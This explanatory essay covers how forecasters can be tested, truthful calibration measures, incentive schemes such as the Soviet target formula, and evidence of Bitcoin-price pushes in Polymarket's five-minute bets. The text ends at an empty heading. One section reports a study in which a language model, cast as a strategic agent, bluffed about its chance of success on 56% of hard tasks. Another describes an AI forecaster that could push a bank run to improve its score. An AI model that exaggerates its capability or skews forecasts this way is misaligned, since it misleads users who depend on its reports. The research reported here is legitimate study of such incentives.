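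These theorems also apply to proper scores when a tester uses one to pass or fail a single forecaster. The best possible Brier score is 0.25 if each day's rain is a fair coin flip and 0 if it rains every other day. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether a score of 0.25 is perfect or useless. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing forecasters but can't show whether a single forecaster knows the true probabilities.

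### Ways to expose her

The theorems assume that the tester knows nothing about the events, sees only one forecaster and looks only at the forecasts she made. He can do better if he drops any of these assumptions, though some of the alternatives are impractical.

Comparing rivals is the most useful method. In the town with alternating rain, the tester can look at the days when the ignorant forecaster said 50% and the other said 100%. It rained on all of them, so the ignorant forecaster fails. The other forecaster's 100% was correct whatever her rival said. Feinberg and Stewart call this check "cross-calibration". They proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass it in the long run, whatever her rivals do. Another method compares the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. After ten days, the informed forecaster has given it a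 probability of 1 and the ignorant one has given it 1 in 1,024. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a guarantee for such comparisons: if one of the two forecasters is informed, either the test identifies her or the other's forecasts are close to hers, in which case a client loses little by choosing the wrong one.

The guarantee holds only if at least one rival knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none does, they can all independently produce false forecasts that pass. And if an ignorant forecaster knows exactly how her rival makes forecasts, she can prepare for the comparison as she can for other tests.

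A tester can also rule out some kinds of weather in advance and fail anyone whose forecasts assume them. Al-Najjar and colleagues considered events whose long-run frequencies a forecaster can learn from data. Their tester asks the forecaster to name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict those frequencies precisely, which an ignorant forecaster can't do reliably. But *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) proves that an ignorant forecaster can still pass when the tester has only a finite amount of data and allows only events whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias.

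The tester could instead demand a complete theory, including what the forecaster would have predicted if past events had gone differently. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. It seems impractical for a political forecaster, who would have to state her probabilities for every possible history of the world. Foster and Vohra also warn that tests based on complete theories can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

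Some tests are too hard for an ignorant forecaster to pass in practice. Fortnow and Vohra designed one in which part of the sequence of outcomes represents a large number and the rest represents its factors. The tester can easily check the factors by multiplying them. But to be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would need a fast way of finding them, which would also break many commercial encryption systems. The theorems therefore guarantee that a strategy exists, but not that she could always compute it.

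*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. The tester tries to choose terms that an expert will accept and a charlatan will refuse. The paper proves that the tester can succeed when the expert can gather more information after accepting, because the chance to learn more makes the contract worth more to her.

### Calibration measures that don't reward lying

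Other researchers have kept calibration as the goal and tried to remove the reward for misreporting. They want a measure with three properties. Its average error should shrink towards zero as a well-calibrated forecaster's record grows, it should not do so for a badly calibrated forecaster, and a forecaster should expect the lowest error when she reports what she believes. The Brier score has the last two properties but not the first, since an honest forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25 on every toss.

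Hartline and colleagues found the first measure with all three properties, for forecasters who submit all their forecasts before learning any outcomes. Their main change was to square each group's error before adding the errors together. In the earlier example, the forecaster had two groups that were each one event off, which the usual measures count as a total error of two. If she merges the groups by saying 50% for everything, the usual error is zero when the two errors were in opposite directions and two when they were in the same direction, so merging can lower her error but never raise it. With squaring, the separate groups count as 1² + 1² = 2, and the merged group counts as either 0² = 0 or 2² = 4. If the two cases are equally likely, merging no longer lowers the expected error.

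The full measure, called averaged two-bin calibration error, works as follows:

1. The scorer picks a dividing line at random between 0% and 100% and splits the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each part, he takes the difference between the sum of the probabilities and the number of events that happened, and squares it.
3. He adds the two squares and divides by the square of the total number of forecasts.
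4. The final error is the average over all possible dividing lines.

An honest forecaster's errors come only from luck, and the expected error from luck is the same however the forecasts are grouped. Misreporting can't reduce that error and may add to it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to questions with more than two answers. It finds that applying the two-answer measure directly to a forecaster's confidence in her chosen answer would again reward misreporting, and it gives a corrected version.

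Forecasters who learn outcomes as they go are harder to keep honest, because they can offset past errors with later forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues proposed measuring calibration on a random half of the forecasts, averaged over all the possible choices. In the three-day cycle, a dishonest forecaster's false 50% then offsets the error she wanted to cancel only in the choices that include both forecasts. The researchers proved that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable one, which limits any gain from lying. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) adds that a low error on this measure doesn't guarantee good results for people who base decisions on the forecasts.

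Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no measure that recognizes good calibration can completely remove the incentive to lie. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather for ten days, and then it is certain to rain for ten more. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days will all be dry. In that rare case, an honest forecaster's ten forecasts of 50% look terrible. If she keeps saying 50% while it rains, instead of 100%, she ends up with ten wet days out of twenty and looks perfectly calibrated. This example assumes that the order of the days doesn't affect the measure, but the full proof does not.

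The unavoidable gain can be extremely small, because it is available only after a very unlikely run of luck. Gokul and colleagues built measures under which honesty is very nearly the best strategy. The measures ignore any calibration error small enough to be bad luck, so an honest forecaster seldom has an error to reduce by lying, and they add a small multiple of the Brier score, which penalizes lying. The guarantee applies only to long records, though. In one version, the error ignored is 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of forecasts, which is 0.1 after 10,000 forecasts but 0.32 after 100.

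None of these measures was designed to detect ignorance. If each of 100 events is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who knows each event's chance has an expected error of 0.0009 on the measure by Hartline and colleagues, and one who always says 50% has an expected error of 0.0025. Both errors shrink towards zero as the number of events grows, but the two forecasters' Brier scores stay at about 0.09 and 0.25.

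### On a real leaderboard

Foster and Hart's method makes a forecaster calibrated but doesn't help her separate likely events from unlikely ones. She gains little from it on most forecasting sites because they rank people by Brier or logarithmic scores, which reward both. The method also works best when she learns each outcome before making the next forecast. On a site where questions stay open for months, she would have to make many forecasts before she knew which errors to offset.

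The theorems matter more when a forecaster advertises her calibration, or when an employer requires good calibration and checks nothing else. Even then, she doesn't need a method that works against a hostile opponent, because real events are not chosen to make her forecasts wrong. She can report how often similar events have happened in the past. If she writes her own questions, she can toss a coin to decide whether each one asks if something will happen or if it won't. If she then always answers 50%, her answers will be calibrated in the long run on any subject.

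A forecaster can also easily lie about a nearly certain event, since she needs only one convenient question. There seems to be little evidence on how often anyone does this. Foster and Hart suggest that the ease of becoming calibrated may help explain why superforecasters and sites like FiveThirtyEight are well calibrated, but they don't claim that these forecasters deliberately offset their errors. They propose checking whether new errors tend to go in the opposite direction from old ones. This test would be useful to an organiser with a complete log, although an honest forecaster who learns from her mistakes might show a similar pattern.

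Calibration is also a noisy measure when a forecaster has made few predictions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 70% chance each will see six or fewer happen about 35% of the time. Many volunteer forecasters answer too few questions for their calibration to be measured reliably.

A forecaster without knowledge of her own can sometimes get a good Brier score too, by using somebody else's knowledge. *Calibeating* proves that if she can see an expert's forecasts, she can replace each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the expert gave the same forecast. In the long run, her Brier score beats the expert's by the whole calibration part of the expert's score. In the town with alternating rain, she would soon learn to say 100% whenever the cautious expert says 75%, and 0% whenever the expert says 25%. Her forecasts are more useful than the expert's,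 but an employer who hired her instead of the expert would lose the source of her accuracy. Sealed forecasts would prevent the copying.

Calibration is still worth having, because it lets people use a forecast without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, she can use the same rule everywhere. They also describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were poorly calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than was forecast. When the company introduced a model that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the buyers stopped correcting for errors the new model didn't make.

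## Predicting what one can influence

A forecaster who reports every probability honestly can still improve her record by changing what happens. Most work on scoring rules assumes that she can't influence the outcome, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which traces an explicit statement of the assumption to McCarthy in 1956. The assumption is safe for forecasts of tomorrow's rain, but it fails when a programmer forecasts whether she will finish her own work, when depositors read a forecast that their bank will collapse, or when a manager picks a project because an adviser gave it the best chance of success.

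A programmer with a 40% chance of finishing a task by Friday has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24 if she forecasts 40%. She can cut it to zero by stopping work and forecasting 0%, just as the builder could perfect her score by making sure her project failed. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how much she wants to finish. Suppose finishing is worth v to her on the Brier scale and her chance of finishing is p. Stopping lowers her expected penalty by p(1 − p) but gives up an expected benefit of pv, so she gains whenever v is less than 1 − p, which is 0.6 for this task.

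The score also discourages ordinary effort on difficult tasks. Working harder to raise her chance of finishing from 20% to 40% increases her expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.24. A better chance of finishing improves her score only above 50%.

Scoring her against the crowd doesn't help. If her colleagues also say 40%, she can beat them by 0.16 by making sure she fails, or by 0.36 by making sure she finishes. A relative score therefore rewards her for surprising people, whether she fails or finishes.

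An organiser can remove the reward for failure by rewarding success too. Suppose he gives a forecaster a credit of 1 for finishing and then subtracts her Brier penalty. If she reports her probability of finishing, p, honestly, her expected score is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². She gets 0.16 on average at 40%, 0.64 at 80% and nothing if she gives up. The credit doesn't depend on her report, so she still does best by reporting honestly. But her total now reflects both her accuracy and whether she finished, so the organiser has to record the Brier score separately if he wants to know how well she forecasts.

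### Targets that managers choose themselves

Soviet planners had a version of this problem with numbers instead of yes-or-no events. A factory manager who received a bonus for beating a target wanted a low target, so she told her superiors that output would be low. A 1971 reform let managers choose their own targets and made the bonus depend on the choice. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) worked out what a manager would do under the new formula.

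The planners first set a tentative target T and a tentative bonus B. The manager then picks her own target t, which changes the planned bonus to

B + b(t − T)

At the end of the year, if her factory has produced y units, the planners adjust the planned bonus for the difference:

add a(y − t) if output reaches the target
subtract c(t − y) if it falls short

The three rates must satisfy 0 < a < b < c. The published Soviet standards required c to be at least 30% above b and a at least 30% below b.

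For example, let T be 100 units and B 1,000 roubles, with a = 5, b = 10 and c = 15. A manager who knows that she will produce 120 units gets 1,200 roubles if she sets a target of 120. If she sets it at 100, she gets 1,000 plus 5 for each of the 20 extra units, or 1,100. If she sets it at 140, her planned bonus is 1,400, but she loses 15 for each of the 20 missing units and also gets 1,100.

In this example, the formula amounts to paying the manager 10 roubles for every unit she produces and fining her 5 for every unit by which she misses her own target, above or below. The fine encourages an accurate forecast. But another unit of output always earns her at least 5 roubles, even if it takes her further from her target, so she never gains by holding back production to make her forecast come true.

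A manager who is unsure of her output will raise her target as long as the likely gain exceeds the likely loss. Adding one unit to the target gains her b − a if she reaches it and costs her c − b if she doesn't. She stops at the target that she has a probability of

(c − b) / (c − a)

of reaching. With the rates above, that is 50%, so the target is her median forecast. If the planners raise c to 25, she picks a target that she is 75% sure of reaching. They can therefore decide how cautious they want the targets to be, and can ask for more caution where a shortage would stop other factories. Weitzman recommended setting b at the social value of a promised unit, a at the value of an unexpected one and c at the cost of an unexpected shortage. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set them.

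This forecast can partly fulfil itself, which is useful to the planners. Suppose a manager can make up a shortfall through extra effort that costs her the equivalent of 20 roubles a unit, while the penalty is 25. She will always make it up, and Weitzman showed that she then chooses her target as if the penalty were 20. She picks a target that she has a two-thirds chance of reaching with normal effort, and works harder in the remaining third of cases.

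The result assumes that the manager cares about her average bonus in the current year, that the planners measure output correctly, and that they keep their promises about the rates. A risk-averse manager picks a lower target, and planners who don't know how risk-averse she is can't tell how much lower.

The most serious difficulty is the "ratchet", planners' habit of basing future targets on past results. Suppose a manager promises and produces one more unit this year, and planners respond by raising T by one unit in each year of the next five-year plan, with B unchanged. The manager earns 10 roubles now and loses 50 later. The reform was meant to weaken the resulting incentive to hold back output by fixing the terms for a whole plan in advance. Weitzman left the later years out of his calculation because the problem was "very messy", and thought it too early to judge the reform's results.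 *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) began to analyse the ratchet with a two-period version of the model.

### The same formula for salespeople

A company that sets sales quotas has the same problem as the Soviet planners. It wants to know how much each territory will sell so that it can plan production, but a salesperson who expects her quota to be based on her forecast will forecast as little as she can. In 1978 Jacob Gonik described a pay scheme he had introduced at IBM in Brazil, which he said worked well. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, writes the pay formula in the same form as Weitzman's, with one commission rate for sales that match the forecast, a lower rate for sales above it and a steeper deduction for sales below it.

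Chen modelled a salesperson who knows whether her market is good or bad, while the company sees only her forecast and her eventual sales. The forecast that serves her best differs from her expected sales by an amount that depends on the pay rates, her attitude to risk and the unpredictability of sales, but not on the state of her market. A company that knows these three factors can correct the forecast and plan production as if she had told it what she knew.

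The scheme motivates her less well. Her effort depends only on the commission rate for correctly forecast sales, so she works equally hard in a good market and a bad one. Chen compared the scheme with a choice of contracts, each with a fixed salary and a single commission rate. One contract might pay $10 a unit with no salary, and another $500 plus $5 a unit. Leaving aside risk and effort, she should take the first if she expects to sell more than 100 units, so her choice also reveals something about her market. In Chen's numerical comparison, the choice of simple contracts gave the company higher expected profits than Gonik's scheme, apparently because it could lead her to vary her effort with the market.

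### Adjusting the result to fit the forecast

Weitzman's and Gonik's schemes both rely on somebody measuring the result independently, but the managers of a listed company publish forecasts of its annual earnings and then help decide what earnings it reports. Accounting rules leave them some judgment, for example about how many customers will fail to pay. If they forecast earnings of $100 million and the business has made $97 million, they can close the gap by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay.

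Ron Kasznik (1999) studied companies whose managers had published earnings forecasts. He found signs that managers used their accounting discretion to raise reported earnings that would otherwise have fallen short of the forecast. The evidence is indirect, because researchers can't observe what earnings would have been without this discretion. They estimate normal accounting adjustments with a statistical model and treat the rest as discretionary, although an unusual year can also produce unusual adjustments. Still, the finding makes a close match between a manager's forecasts and her company's results weak evidence that she can predict its business.

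### When confidence wins the job

A forecast about one's own work often determines whether one gets to do it. In the earlier example of a weather office that approves confident forecasts, the problem could be remedied because the office knew what approval was worth and the forecaster also received a score. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) considers an AI agent that is paid a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds, so only concern for its reputation can discourage it from exaggerating.

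In the experimental version, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. It knows which kind it has, and tells the user either "85%" or "15%". If she knew the truth, she would delegate the easy tasks, for an average gain of 0.75, and do the hard ones herself, for a gain of 0.50 instead of the 0.05 she would average by delegating them.

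The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. A strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees. She also doesn't know whether the agent is able or less able. 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent, but only 20% are for a less able one. The game has two rounds, and she carries what she learned in the first into the second.

Arghal and colleagues proved that honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would take "85%" as proof that the task was easy. If the agent then failed, she would blame bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent could therefore claim 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no more trust than an unlucky honest agent.

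How often the agent bluffs in equilibrium depends on its reputation and on how much it values the next fee. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, it still bluffs every time when it values the present fee more than an 85% chance of losing the next one, since a bluff fails 85% of the time. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to excusing failures as bad luck, and bluffing would become worthwhile again. In the simplest of these equilibria, the user excuses only some failures. If the agent values the next fee three times as much as the present one, she keeps trusting it after about 61% of failures, which makes it indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing.

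The user sees how the agent performs only on the tasks she gives it. An agent that expects to fail can report a 15% chance of success, let her do the work and keep the failure off its record. On a hard task, this report is also honest. The same motive could lead an agent to turn away an easy task to avoid a 15% risk of a visible failure. The paper proves that this happens in equilibrium only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. It also requires strategic agents to exaggerate their chances on hard tasks so often that she finds a low report at least as encouraging as a high one.

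### What a language model did

To see how an AI system would play, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They described the game, told the model that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", and explained that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true probability. They instructed it to maximize its total payment over two rounds and said that the user was rational. They also gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. They varied the user's initial trust and the importance of the second round across 100 combinations, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

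The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where its actual chance was 15%. It reported 15% on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that report low chances to hide by being turned down. The model bluffed in 72% of the cases where the theory predicted it always would. Its stated expectations explain much of this restraint. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model estimated the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure.

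Bluffing on 56% of hard tasks can wipe out the benefit of having an agent. Out of 100 tasks, 50 of them easy, the user would gain 0.25 from honest reports on each easy task compared with doing it herself, or 12.5 in total. If the agent also bluffs on 28 of the hard tasks and she believes it, she loses 0.45 on each, or 12.6 in total. Only about 60% of the tasks it rated at 85% would succeed.

Arghal and colleagues averaged the loss over all their combinations, which included many honest agents, and found that a user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from honest reports. About 71% of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because she could refuse to delegate but still couldn't tell which of the "85%" tasks were easy. The estimated loss depends partly on an assumption, because the model played only the first round.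 The researchers assumed that strategic agents would bluff on every hard task in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurred.

The bluffing rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. The headline figures come from the version with the lowest rate, which had the model work out its expected payments before it answered. The researchers dropped a sixth version, which didn't explain the user's aims, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent would always report the opposite of the truth.

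They also tested the model on multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it its chance of being right. It answered each question once with no game and once as a strategic agent in the first round:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

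Its overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from less accurate answers rather than higher stated confidence. The researchers could not establish why its accuracy fell. Its confidence also became less informative, which is a clearer sign of distortion. The average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points.

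These results show what one model did after being given a strategic role and a financial goal. They don't show that AI agents exaggerate on their own initiative, or that newer models would behave the same way. The theoretical problem, though, arises for any agent that earns the same fee for success and failure.

The user could change the fee. If the agent received 0.10 for a success and had to pay the user 0.10 for a failure, it would break even on tasks with a 50% chance of success. Under those terms, the user would also gain from delegating only when the chance was above 50%. The agent would want the easy tasks and refuse the hard ones, even with no reputation to protect. This arrangement requires a clear test of success and an owner who accepts liability for failures. The user also learns only whether a task's chance of success is above or below 50%.

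### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can affect an event even if the forecaster does nothing else. For example, customers may be more likely to support a product launch if they expect it to succeed. If publishing a forecast of r makes the true chance of success 0.2 + 0.6r, only a forecast of 50% will be correct after people have read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a "fixed point" and use it as their standard of honesty.

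The Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to choose it. A forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. If she announces 100%, the true chance rises to 80% and her expected penalty is 0.20. If she announces 0%, it falls to 20% and the penalty is again 0.20. For any report r, the expected penalty is

0.25 − 0.2(r − 0.5)²

so the honest forecast is the worst one she could give.

Weaker influence distorts the forecast less, but some distortion usually remains. If the true chance is 0.24 + 0.2r, where r is the forecaster's report, the honest forecast is the fixed point, 30%. Her best report is about 23%, which makes the true chance about 29%. Near the honest forecast, a small misreport lowers her expected score only by its square, while making the event more predictable raises her score by an amount roughly proportional to the misreport. She therefore gains by moving her report a little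 towards certainty. The exception is a fixed point of exactly 50%, where a small change in the chance hardly affects predictability.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. For every strictly proper score, there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report, even when the event's probability changes by less than the forecast does. If that probability depends smoothly on the forecast, and the relationship isn't specially chosen, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless the fixed point is a forecast of certainty. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. Chan (2022) also found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation in a model that includes audits. Chan constructed a simple class of scores that do deter it.

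The direction of the distortion can matter more than its size. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to. In their formula, the chance of a run after a forecast of r is

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once published. The Brier score treats the calm forecast of 10% and the alarming one of 90% as equally good, with an expected penalty of 0.09 each. A forecast of 100% is better still, because it makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected penalty of only 0.054. A system that cared only about its score would announce that the bank was certain to fail.

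For yes-or-no questions, the organiser can reduce the error by changing the score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if he knows a limit on the forecast's influence, he can bring the best report as close as he likes to a fixed point. One score that works for the bank, with higher numbers better, is

e^(−20r) × (1 + 20r) if there is no run
e^(−20r) × (20r − 19) if there is one

The system then does best by reporting about 8%, which makes the true chance about 9%. This score favours forecasts that keep the bank safe, and the mirror-image score would favour a run, so the organiser has to decide which outcome he prefers. A small misreport also lowers the forecaster's score nearly 3,000 times as much when the true chance is 10% as when it is 50%, so she has little reason to be careful about the less certain cases. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no score can make the error arbitrarily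 small when there are more than two possible outcomes.

Another approach is to train the forecaster in a way that doesn't reward influence. In the product example, a system might start with a forecast of 80%, observe that such launches succeed 68% of the time, and change its forecast to 68%. It would then observe a success rate of 61%, and so on until it reached 50%. At each step it matches its forecast to the observed frequency, without taking into account that the forecast affects that frequency. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several procedures of this kind end at or near a fixed point, as do prediction markets. The fixed point isn't necessarily a good one. The newspaper's system would move down to 10% if it started at 50%, but if it started at 70%, it would move up to 90% and the bank would probably fail.

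Keeping a forecast secret until after the event stops it from influencing the outcome, but also makes it useless as a warning. An organiser could instead publish most forecasts and score only a random few that he kept sealed. The forecaster would then have no reason to manipulate the public, but she would be predicting what happens when nobody reads her forecast. Readers of the published forecasts would have to work out for themselves how much publication changes the odds.

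### Forecasts that choose between options

A forecast has the most influence when someone uses it to make a decision. For example, a manager who can build one of two designs might ask an adviser how likely each is to work. The adviser believes that design A has a 10% chance and design B a 70% chance. The manager will build the design with the higher forecast and apply the Brier score only to that forecast, because he will never learn whether the other design would have worked.

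If the adviser is honest, the manager builds B and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.21. If she instead says that B has no chance at all, he builds A, her honest forecast of 10% for A has an expected penalty of 0.09, and nobody finds out that she lied about B. Her only motive for lying is to be judged on the more predictable design, since she has no stake in either and isn't trying to please anyone.

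Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that proper scores can fail to guarantee honest forecasts when the forecasts determine the decision in this way. Yiling Chen and colleagues (2014) studied how to restore this guarantee by giving every option some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) also describes random choice as the way to make such forecasts reliable.

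Here is how it would work for the two designs:

1. The adviser gives a probability for each design.
2. The manager uses a lottery that picks the design with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time.
3. He builds the design that the lottery picks and works out the adviser's Brier penalty for it.
4. He divides the penalty by the probability that the lottery had of picking that design, so a penalty on the less favoured one counts 20 times over.

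The division cancels the effect of the lottery's odds, so on average the adviser receives the full penalty for both forecasts, whichever design she favours. Her average penalty is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 if she reports honestly and 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 if she claims that B has no chance.

To keep the adviser honest, the manager must sometimes build the worse design, a risk few people would accept when choosing a surgical operation. In this example the lottery lowers his chance of success from 70% to 67%. He could reduce the loss to 0.6 percentage points by choosing the worse design only 1% of the time, but he would then have to multiply some penalties by 100, and a risk-averse adviser would hedge. He must also build design A whenever the lottery picks it. If the adviser expects him to ignore an unwelcome draw, she again has nothing to lose by lying.

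If the manager needs only a good recommendation, he can avoid the lottery by using the credit for success described earlier. The adviser then expects p² from the chosen design, which is 0.49 for B and 0.01 for A. Her best strategy is to steer him to B and report its chance of success honestly. Her forecast for A could be any number below 70%, so he learns little about the design he rejects.

This remedy doesn't carry over to decision markets, in which many people bet on what would happen under each option. In the usual arrangement, described in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024), the organiser runs a market for each option, uses the prices to choose one, and cancels all trades on the others. Each trader earns money by improving on the previous forecast, so she wants the organiser to choose the option for which the market's forecast is least accurate.

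Suppose the market gives option A a 70% chance of success and option B a 60% chance, but one trader knows that the true figures are 75% and 30%. If she corrects both prices, the organiser chooses A and she earns an average of 0.05² = 0.0025. If she instead pushes A's price down to 20% and corrects B's to 30%, the organiser chooses B, which is the worse option. The market then cancels her false trade on A, and she earns an average of 0.3² = 0.09 for her accurate trade on B. Other traders could undo the manipulation if they saw it in time, but she can prevent that by trading at the last moment.

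## Tampering with outcomes and with the sources that settle them

The forecasters in the last examples could influence an outcome because it depended on their own work or because people acted on their forecasts. But anyone with enough to gain from an outcome may try to tamper with it. They can change the event, as when someone who has bet on a football match bribes a player. They can change its measurement, for example by pouring water into a rain gauge. Or they can change the ruling, for example by persuading the person who settles the question that a light drizzle counts as rain.

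### When tampering pays

For someone who cares only about her average gain, any of these pays if

stake × change in the chance of winning > cost + expected penalty

A bettor's stake in the outcome is the difference between what she gets if she wins and what she gets if she loses, which may be far more than she bet. Her expected penalty for tampering is the penalty she would face if caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

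Suppose a site takes bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, as measured by one thermometer at an airport. One evening, when the highest reading so far is 18°C, a bettor pays $120 for shares that will pay $21,600 if the final figure is higher. That price implies a 1 in 180 chance of winning. She can't warm up Paris by midnight, but she could heat the thermometer with equipment that might cost $50. If that would raise her chance of winning to 90%, it is worth about $19,300 to her. If getting caught would be as bad for her as losing $200,000, the chance of it would have to be almost 10% to deter her.

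She could also try to change the ruling, perhaps by arguing that the rules refer to a different thermometer. Raising her chance of winning by only two percentage points would be worth $432, which might justify an evening of arguing on a forum.

Long shots are the most tempting bets to tamper with. If she had spent the same $120 on a favourite at 90 cents a share, she would receive $133 if it won. Tampering could raise her chance of winning by at most ten percentage points, which is worth $13. Her gain also grows with the size of her bet, while the cost of heating a thermometer stays the same.

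### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

The most detailed evidence of tampering with an event comes from Polymarket, the prediction market behind the staged wins. In February 2026 it launched a bet on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. An "up" share pays $1 if the price at the end is at least as high as at the start, and a new round begins every five minutes, day and night. Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges, supplies both prices. Someone who holds "up" shares can therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price briefly above the starting point and win.

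Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest exchange for Bitcoin. They measured the gap between purchases and sales in each ten-second period of every five-minute round. They compared the 100 days before Polymarket offered any bets of this kind with the first 56 days of the five-minute bet.

Before the launch, trading in the last ten seconds of a round looked like trading in the rest of it. Afterwards, the gap between purchases and sales in those seconds grew by about 50% relative to the rest of the round. Trading also moved the price more, and about a tenth of the final move reversed within the next ten seconds. News about Bitcoin should have a lasting effect on its price, so a reversal suggests that somebody had pushed the price. In the 6% of rounds still close to even ten seconds before the end, the late surge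 was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and a quarter of the final move reversed.

In the median round, about 105,000 one-dollar shares changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The smaller market could still affect the larger one, because a manipulator doesn't have to outweigh five minutes of trading. Bitcoin's price moved by only 0.066% in the median round, so a small push at the right moment could decide a close one.

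Ordinary bettors can lose even when nobody manipulates the price. In the model by Dai and colleagues, the dealers who set Bitcoin's price see that someone has bought "up" shares but don't know whether the buyer is a manipulator. They therefore treat a late purchase of Bitcoin as a possible attempt to push the price up, and raise it by less than they otherwise would. This makes "up" slightly less likely to win. A manipulator can offset that by pushing the price up, but an ordinary buyer of "up" shares has paid for better odds than she gets.

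#### Favourites that lost at the last moment

Dai and colleagues looked for the rounds most likely to contain a push by dividing the gap between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same round. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, as manipulated. The measure doesn't use the odds on Polymarket or the result of the bet. The labelled rounds were more common overnight and at weekends, when a given amount of money moves the price further.

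They then looked at how often the less likely side won when the heavy late trading favoured it:

| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the end | Underdog's wins with a push in its favour | Underdog's wins in normal rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60% to 70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70% to 80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80% to 90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90% to 100% | 34% | 1% |

A side that was nearly certain to win therefore lost about one time in three when heavy late trading went against it (the middle column). This is a large effect, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because favourites would also lose more often if the traders were reacting to real news. In the bottom row, where the favourite had at least a 90% chance, heavy trading supported it in 300 rounds and opposed it in 304. A manipulator gains very little by helping a side that almost always wins anyway, so many of these bursts of trading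 were probably ordinary trades.

The best evidence for manipulation is the table combined with the other findings. Large trades started to cluster in the last ten seconds of each round when Polymarket launched its bet, and did so mainly when the result was still in doubt, which would not have happened if they were ordinary trades.

#### Traders protecting themselves

The main innocent explanation is that Polymarket's market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell shares, were protecting themselves. A market maker who has sold many "up" shares will lose money if Bitcoin rises, so she may buy some Bitcoin to offset the loss. (Traders call this hedging, in a different sense from a forecaster's hedging.)

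Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of the shares, so a market maker has almost nothing to offset. Yet pushes changed the result most dramatically in those rounds. Second, market makers built up their exposure gradually over the five minutes, while the matching purchases of Bitcoin came in a burst at the end.

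The timing argument is less persuasive for close rounds. If Bitcoin is very close to its starting price with ten seconds left, a tiny move will decide whether each share is worth a dollar or nothing, so a market maker has more reason to trade then than earlier. Some of the late surge in close rounds could therefore be innocent. This explanation is much weaker for the one-sided rounds.

#### Who made the money

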